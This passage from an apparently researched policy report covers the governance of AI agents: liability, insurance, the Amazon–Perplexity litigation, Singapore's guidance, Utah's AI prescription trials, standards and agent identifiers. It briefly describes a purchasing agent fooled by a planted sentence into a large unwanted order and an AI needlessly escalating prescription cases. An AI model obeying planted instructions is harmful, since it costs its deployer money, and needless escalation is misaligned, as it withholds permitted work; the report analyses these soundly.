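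Better protection costs money. If one customer in ten lost $30,000 each year and the provider paid in full, the average cost would be $3,000 per customer, or a quarter of the $12,000 annual fee. Some customers would prefer the lower price, especially if they can set their own limits. A small retailer may have no choice, because a large provider will not rewrite its standard terms for one customer.

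The contract also binds only the companies that signed it. The retailer cannot use the $12,000 limit against the wholesaler, and it may have no contract with the model provider or the publishers of the agent's tools.

### When a website refuses the agent

Contracts also affect where an agent may shop. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store, and objected that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI. A district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, based mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking.

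In August, the Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The judges held that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. On the evidence before them, the user accessed Amazon using the assistant as a tool, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

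The ruling does not give agents a right to enter any website. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and it did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

Amazon then relied more on contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint later that month, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. This could matter because the judges limited their ruling to the facts before them. Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon argues that shopping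 agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. But Amazon also sells its own AI agents, and the appeals court thought an injunction would reduce consumers' choice.

For now, a website can try to block an agent and enforce its terms against customers who agreed to them, but it may not be able to use hacking law against the company that made the agent. The retailer should therefore check its suppliers' terms before its agent orders from them. If the agent breaks those terms, the retailer could lose its account, even if another company built the agent.

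### Insurance and private certification

Insurance could spread the remaining losses and reward companies that reduce them. Suppose an insurer expects a purchasing agent to cause a $50,000 loss in 10% of years if it has no approval step, and in 2% of years if it has one. The average annual loss is $5,000 without the step and $1,000 with it. If the insurer adds 40% for its costs and profit, the premiums are $7,000 and $1,400. The retailer would then save $5,600 a year in premiums by adding the approval step, which gives it a reason to do so before any lawsuit.

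Ordinary policies may not cover the heaters. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries to other people and damage to their property. Crime insurance may cover payments that an employee is tricked into making, but an agent is not an employee. Some insurers are also narrowing their cover. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI. In 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a broader clause excluding almost any use of AI from certain policies for company directors and professional services.

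Other companies see a market in insuring AI. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company that assesses AI systems, began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI that performs worse than expected. Such a policy suits an agent whose performance deteriorates, but it might not pay for the heaters if the agent had always been this easy to fool and the assessment had recorded that.

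The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, combines insurance with certification against its own standard for agents, AIUC-1. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced in early 2026 that it had obtained insurance based on this certification. Private certification has a conflict of interest, because the company seeking the certificate usually pays for it, but a certifier that also bears part of the insured losses has a reason to be strict. American insurers similarly inspected the steam boilers they insured in the nineteenth century. Agents can change much faster than boilers, however, so a certificate may be out of date as soon as the agent's provider replaces the model.

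The main objection to relying on insurers is that they have little data on losses. In the example, the insurer needs to know that the risk is 2%. If it has insured 100 similar companies for a year without a claim, the 95% upper bound on the annual claim rate is about 3% by the rule of three, but the true rate could also be 0.1%. The average annual loss per company would be $1,500 at 3% and $50 at 0.1%, so a fair premium could differ 30-fold. Data from last year's models may not help much.

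Many customers may also suffer losses at the same time. If all 100 companies use the same agent and one planted sentence fools every copy, the insurer owes $5 million. Premiums of $1,400 each bring in $140,000 a year, so the insurer would need almost 36 years of premiums to cover that attack. Insurers can limit each payout, restrict how many customers use the same model, or exclude attacks that hit many customers at once, but each of these leaves more of the risk with deployers.

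Insurers can partly make up for missing claims data with tests and inspections, and they also sold cyber insurance before they had long records. That precedent is only mildly encouraging, because in 2021 Jamie MacColl and colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found that cyber insurance had improved companies' security less than policymakers had hoped. Insurance is most likely to encourage safeguards that insurers can easily verify, such as a spending limit, and less likely to improve things they can hardly observe, such as how carefully an engineer reads approval requests.

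### Careless deployment and lost benefits

Companies that have to pay for more of the harm their agents cause will deploy fewer of them. Whether that is good depends on which agents they give up. Consider two agents that both harm outsiders even though their deployers have taken reasonable care:

| Yearly amounts | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer's profit before any compensation | $15,000 | $15,000 |
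| Benefit to others that the deployer cannot charge for | $0 | $30,000 |
| Remaining harm to outsiders | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Overall effect on society | –$5,000 | +$25,000 |
| Deployer's result under negligence | +$15,000 | +$15,000 |
| Deployer's result under strict liability | –$5,000 | –$5,000 |

Under a negligence rule, the deployer uses both agents, and outsiders in effect subsidise the harmful Agent A. Under strict liability, the deployer uses neither, and society loses the benefits of Agent B. A government could combine strict liability with a subsidy for agents like B, but it would have to identify them first.

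Research on other products suggests that moderate liability need not reduce innovation. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that US manufacturers with higher liability costs tended to spend more on research, except when those costs were very high. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to invent a safer product.

Holding suppliers liable can also reduce innovation by the companies that buy from them. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied medical implants, whose makers depended on large chemical companies for materials. When the suppliers' risk of lawsuits rose around 1990, patents for new implants fell sharply, but the suppliers' patenting of these materials did not fall significantly. Implants were a small market for the suppliers, so they could withdraw without losing much revenue. A model provider might similarly stop serving small companies that build agents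 for risky work if it became liable for everything those agents did. However, the effect may be weaker because agents are a much more important market for model providers than implants were for chemical companies.

The case for stricter liability is strongest when an agent harms people who never agreed to its use. The retailer and its provider can negotiate who pays for unwanted heaters, set a spending limit and adjust the price. Someone whose data the agent leaks cannot negotiate with either company, and under a negligence rule that person bears the loss if the companies took reasonable care or if nobody can prove that they did not.

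## How governments choose between guidance, trials, standards and binding rules

Liability compensates people after an agent has harmed them, if they can prove their case. A government can also try to prevent the harm, but it must then act before anyone knows which agents will cause it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

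Agents are still early in this process. Companies are still settling how agents identify themselves and ask for permission, so governments could influence both, but they know little about how often agents cause harm outside tests. In five years governments may know much more, but by then many companies may no longer employ the people who used to do the agents' work.

### Acting early or waiting for evidence

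Under a precautionary approach, a developer has to show that a technology is safe before selling it. The best argument for this is that some harm is irreversible, and a regulator that waits for proof of harm may act only after people have been hurt. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in countries that had already allowed it. But precaution also harms people who are harder to identify, such as patients who die waiting for a useful medicine that arrives five years late.

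Permission by default lets companies release a technology unless someone shows that it does serious harm. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made the case for it in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). Regulators often guess badly about technologies that few people have used, as the royal commission did, while users soon discover what is useful and what is dangerous. Courts can still make careless companies pay. This works well if people notice the harm, can reverse it, and can make the company that caused it pay, but badly if an agent overcharges each customer by a few cents and nobody complains.

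Adaptive regulation starts with a limited permission or a provisional rule, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. Its main attraction is that the government can learn about a technology while it is still easy to change. Collingridge similarly wanted decision-makers to prefer options whose errors they could detect quickly and correct easily, because he doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem. The retailer does the same when it holds outgoing payments for a day. However, adaptive regulation needs a regulator that can collect good evidence and is willing to withdraw a service people have come to rely on. Companies also find it harder to plan when the rules may change every year.

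A government can use different approaches for different agents. Precaution makes most sense when a single error could be catastrophic and irreversible. Permission by default is better suited to agents whose errors are easy to reverse and whose deployer bears the consequences. Many agents fall between these cases, including those that handle people's health or money, and the adaptive approach is most useful for them.

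### Comparing four tools

Governments can put these approaches into practice in several ways:

| Tool | Speed | Evidence it produces | Enforceability | Burden on small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Months | Mostly companies' own accounts | None by itself | Low, since they can ignore it |
| Supervised trial | Months to arrange, a year or more to run | Results from real use, but on few people | Strong, because the regulator can end the trial | High for participants, none for others |
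| Technical standard | Years | Comparable test results, if it specifies a test | Weak unless a law, customer or insurer requires it | High to help write, moderate to follow |
| Control before release | Days or weeks for each model | Detailed tests, which may stay secret | Strong | Low if it covers only the largest developers |

A law can give any of these more force, as the EU's AI Act does for technical standards.

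### Singapore's voluntary guidance

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital ministry, MDDI, invited companies to send feedback and examples of how they used agents. IMDA published a revised framework on 20 May, after hearing from more than 60 companies. By comparison, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for recruitment agents will not apply until December 2027.

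The revision added coverage of risks from groups of agents, and it made system complexity and the use of bought-in agents part of the risk assessment. It also added 15 case studies and advice on tracking how often reviewers override agents and on managing small changes. One case study covers OpenClaw, a personal assistant first released only six months earlier. A legislature could hardly have responded so quickly.

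It is much harder to tell whether the framework has made agents safer. The case studies show that some companies take the recommended precautions, but several had started before the framework existed. GovTech introduced its coding agents in October 2025, for example, and Google's trial with the Singaporean government began that August. To some extent, IMDA was writing down what careful organisations already did. Doing so can still help other organisations, but these earlier cases are not evidence that the guidance changed anyone's behaviour.

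Companies that volunteer a case study are also probably more careful than most. A better test would be to ask a random sample of Singaporean companies which controls they use, record their agents' failures, and repeat the survey a year later. Even then, other influences, such as a well-publicised accident, could explain an improvement.

Voluntary guidance can gain some force indirectly. The law firm Baker McKenzie advises organisations to compare their own controls with the updated framework. Customers could write parts of it into contracts, and courts could consult it when deciding whether a deployer had taken reasonable care. Small companies can adopt the parts they need, though a ten-person company may struggle to apply a document of more than 50 pages. The guidance has the least effect on companies that ignore it, which may include those whose agents most need better controls.

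### Utah's trial of AI prescriptions

A regulatory sandbox allows limited trials under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes how the state runs one for AI. A company asks for relief from a particular state rule, and both the office and the agency responsible for that rule must agree. The purpose is to find out whether the rule should change.

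On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year trial in which AI prescribes acne treatments. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients pay for a $4.99 subscription, give health information and upload photos of their faces. The system then recommends a treatment and checks on the patient every week. Its action-space is small. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it can choose only from approved treatments for the skin and cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

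Supervision becomes lighter in stages:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
2. The system issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them each day afterwards. ASCO AI in Oncology and KSL report that this stage covers about 500 more patients, while Becker's Hospital Review reports that it ends with the 500th patient overall.
3. Physicians review a sample every week.

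The state has real power over participants. The office says it can end any agreement at any time, and that a tool usually has to agree with the clinicians who check it at a set rate before supervision is reduced. Companies report every month, and the office checks the main figures. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service. The office requires participants to carry insurance for harm the AI causes or set aside their own money to cover it.

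These conditions are demanding for a small company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires applicants to submit a demonstration that the state can try to break, their own test cases and their insurance policy. Most applicants revise their proposals several times. The reviews may cost less than this preparation, since a physician who spends five minutes on each of 600 patients would need 50 hours.

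### What a clean record would show

If the first 100 prescriptions contain no errors, the rule of three (3/*n*) gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3%. After 500 prescriptions without an error, the limit falls to 0.6%. These figures are useful for deciding whether to relax supervision, but they leave out a lot.

A flawless record is unlikely. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. If the true rate is 96% and every disagreement counts as an error, the chance of no errors in 100 cases is less than 2%. If clinicians disagreed in four of 100 cases, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 9%. Many disagreements may be harmless differences of opinion, so the state has to define what counts as an error before it starts counting.

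Agreement with a physician doesn't prove that a prescription is right either, because the physician may be working from the same photographs and answers as the AI. For example, doctors avoid some acne creams during pregnancy, but if a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, the AI and the physician may make the same mistake. A review on the day of the prescription also can't detect side effects that appear weeks later. Nolla's weekly check-ins could reveal some of them if patients keep answering.

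The overall limit can hide a problem in a smaller group. Suppose 50 of the 500 patients have dark skin, on which acne can look different. Even if all 50 prescriptions are correct, the true error rate for these patients could be almost 6%. Nolla's medical adviser also hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, but results from adults would provide little evidence about younger patients.

Finally, the trial has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients do better or worse than they would with a dermatologist, or with no treatment because the wait was too long. An error rate of 0.6% would mean 600 errors among 100,000 patients, which might be acceptable if most involved mild rashes and physicians would make more.

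### How criticism changed an earlier trial

Utah had already seen the problem with overall averages in a trial of Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Supervision could originally be relaxed after 250 prescriptions in total. Even if all 250 had been correct, a group of drugs that accounted for only 25 of them could have had an error rate of up to 11%. The state now requires 250 prescriptions in each group. If all of those are correct, the error rate in each group could still be up to 1.2%.

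Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended in the first five months. They wanted more information on the rest. A second physician then reviewed those cases, which raised the share of renewals approved by at least one physician to 97%. The sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. The AI also passed some cases to a physician unnecessarily. The company said it could adjust the system to approve more, but the state wrote in the data sheet, which TechTarget quotes, that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

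In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the trial immediately and objected that nobody had consulted it. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The trial continued, but the state formed a working group with the board, began an independent evaluation and removed two drugs from the list. This is a fair example of adaptive regulation, though much of the pressure to adapt came from outside critics.

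In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) argues that companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them and study performance only after release. He wants national standards, like those for training doctors. The Utah office replies that companies can propose benchmarks, but that it and the relevant agency must approve them, with advice from clinicians. Approval is a check only if the state has the expertise to reject a bad benchmark, and Bressman is right that some states may lack it. But a national licence would also need evidence of how such systems perform with real patients, and careful trials are one way to get it.

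The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review becomes occasional as these trials proceed. This is a serious concern for rare errors. If the AI issues 200 prescriptions a week, one of them dangerous, and physicians review a random 20, they have a 10% chance of seeing the dangerous one. Sampling can reveal a common fault, but it doesn't protect most patients.

A state trial also cannot suspend federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla trial leaves open whether the system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. A company can therefore meet Utah's requirements and still face a federal case.

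### Who writes technical standards

Unlike a trial, which produces evidence about one product, a standard can apply to thousands. In February 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. In its early documents for this work, NIST mostly asked questions. It requested information on how to secure agents, and in a concept paper it asked how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions. These are sensible first steps, but neither gives the retailer a standard to follow.

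NIST helps to organise work on standards, but private bodies and companies write many of them. Anthropic developed MCP and Google developed Agent2Agent, and both later handed their protocols to foundations that other technology companies also support. In the EU, a joint committee of two standards organisations writes the technical standards for the AI Act. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, its members come largely from industry, and universities and civil society groups take little part, often because they lack the resources.

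Engineers who build agents know which rules are workable, and companies are more likely to adopt a protocol they helped to design. But companies also benefit from standards that their products already meet, and large companies can more easily spare staff to help write them. If one engineer spends half a day a week on a standards committee, a company with five engineers gives up 2% of its engineering time, while a company with 5,000 gives up 0.002%. A finished standard can still help small companies, because it saves them from working out every requirement themselves.

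Standards also take a long time to write. The European Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023, and Gardhouse and colleagues expected those for high-risk systems only by the end of 2026. The Commission can write its own specifications if the process fails, but it needs technical staff for that. For agents, a government may do better to start with narrow standards that it can revise separately, such as formats for logs or incident reports, than to wait for one standard that covers everything.

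### Control before release in the United States

A government can stop a model's release within days, much faster than the three years it can take to write a standard. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

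Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The order does not legally require providers to get a licence before selling a model, but a provider that has seen the government force a rival's models off the market has a strong reason to seek approval first. If no provider dares to release a model without the government's agreement, the effect is close to that of a licence requirement.

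A formal licensing law could even be better for companies, because it could require published criteria, set a deadline for decisions and grant a right of appeal. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Without it, outsiders cannot judge whether officials treat companies consistently or test for the right dangers.

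There is still a good case for some control at this stage. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, attackers can start using it the day it is released, and a later fine will not undo the damage. Control is also practical because few companies train such models. Precaution is most convincing here, but it does much less to prevent harm from ordinary agents. A model can pass every test for catastrophic risk and still delete a database because a deployer gave it the wrong password.

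Control before release also affects companies that never deal with the government. If the retailer's agent had relied on one of the withdrawn models, the retailer would have lost access to that model for 19 days. Switching to another model would have meant repeating the agent's tests. The retailer can reduce this risk by testing a second model in advance, but a small company may not be able to afford two sets of tests.

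### Whether regulators have enough staff

To use their powers well, regulators need staff who understand agents. Under the AI Act and related law, EU authorities can demand documents, inspect premises without warning, order a company to withdraw a product and, in some cases, examine source code. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the authorities have enough expertise to use these powers on agents.

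The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, had 125 staff in late 2025, close to its target of 140. They included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and only some worked on enforcing the rules. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice wanted 100 people in the office's AI safety unit alone and 200 for the AI Act as a whole. METR, a research organisation, has 30 staff for the much narrower job of testing what models can do as agents.

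Pay makes recruitment harder. Gardhouse and colleagues compare base salaries, converted to US dollars:

| Employer | Base salary for technical staff |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office, senior roles | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, senior roles | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices, senior roles | $241,000–$422,000, with some above $724,000 |

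The lowest salary in the British range is higher than the highest in the EU range. Base salaries overstate the difference somewhat, because EU officials pay a separate EU tax instead of national income tax and may receive allowances. But the British institute is also a public body, which suggests that a government can pay more than the EU does without matching private companies. The institute also has priority access to national supercomputers, while the AI Act does not specify how the AI Office will get the computing power it needs for testing. Gardhouse and colleagues add that slow procedures and pressure to balance nationalities have delayed hiring in Brussels.

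Dividing supervision between authorities also makes hiring harder. The AI Office normally supervises a recruitment agent if the company that built it also trained the underlying model, but a national authority does if another company built the agent from that model. Each country therefore needs staff who can examine agents, and must compete with the AI Office for the same candidates.

Smaller programmes can also run short of experts. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, asks for help with about 40 proposals for new trials. If each proposal took 100 hours to review properly, all 40 would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. If a state approved them all without adding staff, the trials would get little supervision. A government with few experts should run fewer trials and choose those that would settle the most important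 questions.

### Public disclosure and agent identifiers

Governments could also make it easier for others to judge agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, reviewed public information about 30 widely used agents. It found no internal safety test results for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Safety evaluations of the agent itself were public for only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy.

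A company may test its agent thoroughly without publishing anything, so the index measures disclosure, not safety. But an unpublished test is of little use to a buyer such as the retailer. A government could require system providers to publish a short, standard list of facts, including what they tested, how often the agent failed and who checked the results. This would cost much less than a licensing system. Providers might choose easy tests, but if they had to describe them, researchers and rivals could point that out.

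Disclosure describes a product in general, but a company dealing with an agent may need to know whose agent it is. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) describes a wider range of shared systems outside the agents themselves. Some would link an agent's actions to a person or company, and others would help people report incidents or reverse harmful actions.

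An identifier could have prevented the retailer's unwanted order for 1,000 patio heaters. If the order had carried a signed credential showing that the agent acted for the retailer and could spend at most $5,000, the wholesaler's software could have rejected the $50,000 order automatically. If several wholesalers later found that the same agent product was easy to fool, they could have used its identifier to suspend it until the system provider fixed the fault.

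Criminals can leave out an identifier or steal one, so the system works only if shops treat unidentified agents with more caution. Identifiers could also let companies track what people buy across many websites. A shop often needs to know only that someone has accepted responsibility for the agent, so a trusted organisation could confirm this without revealing the customer's name. Large platforms could also use identifiers to block competitors' agents, which is a harder problem. If a government makes identifiers compulsory, it should also decide when a platform may refuse an agent that has one.

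Rules for how AI agents identify themselves could be much easier to set early. The original email system had no reliable way to verify a sender, and companies have spent decades adding partial remedies. Agent identification will be similarly difficult to change once hundreds of millions of agents depend on incompatible systems. But if governments choose one detailed design now, they could lock in a bad one. They could instead agree on what an identifier must prove and let companies develop different ways to prove it.

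### Coordination between countries

An agent may run on an American model, work for a Singaporean company and place orders with a supplier in the Netherlands. In *Governing AI Agents: Cascading Risks, Coordinated Action*, Mohanty (2026) lists cross-border disputes among the main unresolved problems. He wants national AI safety institutes to lead the development of standards for identifying agents and tracing their actions, through a process open to everyone affected. Singapore is pursuing some coordination through an Association of Southeast Asian Nations working group on AI governance, which it leads.

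Common standards would spare small companies from meeting different technical requirements in every market, but agreement takes time and countries may settle on whatever the least willing one accepts. A practical first step would be to work on shared tests and incident reports, while each country continues to decide for itself whether an AI may prescribe medicine. Baek and colleagues found that the same model can score very differently on the same tasks in the Singaporean and Korean test systems. Until countries understand such differences, a regulator has little reason to accept another country's results.
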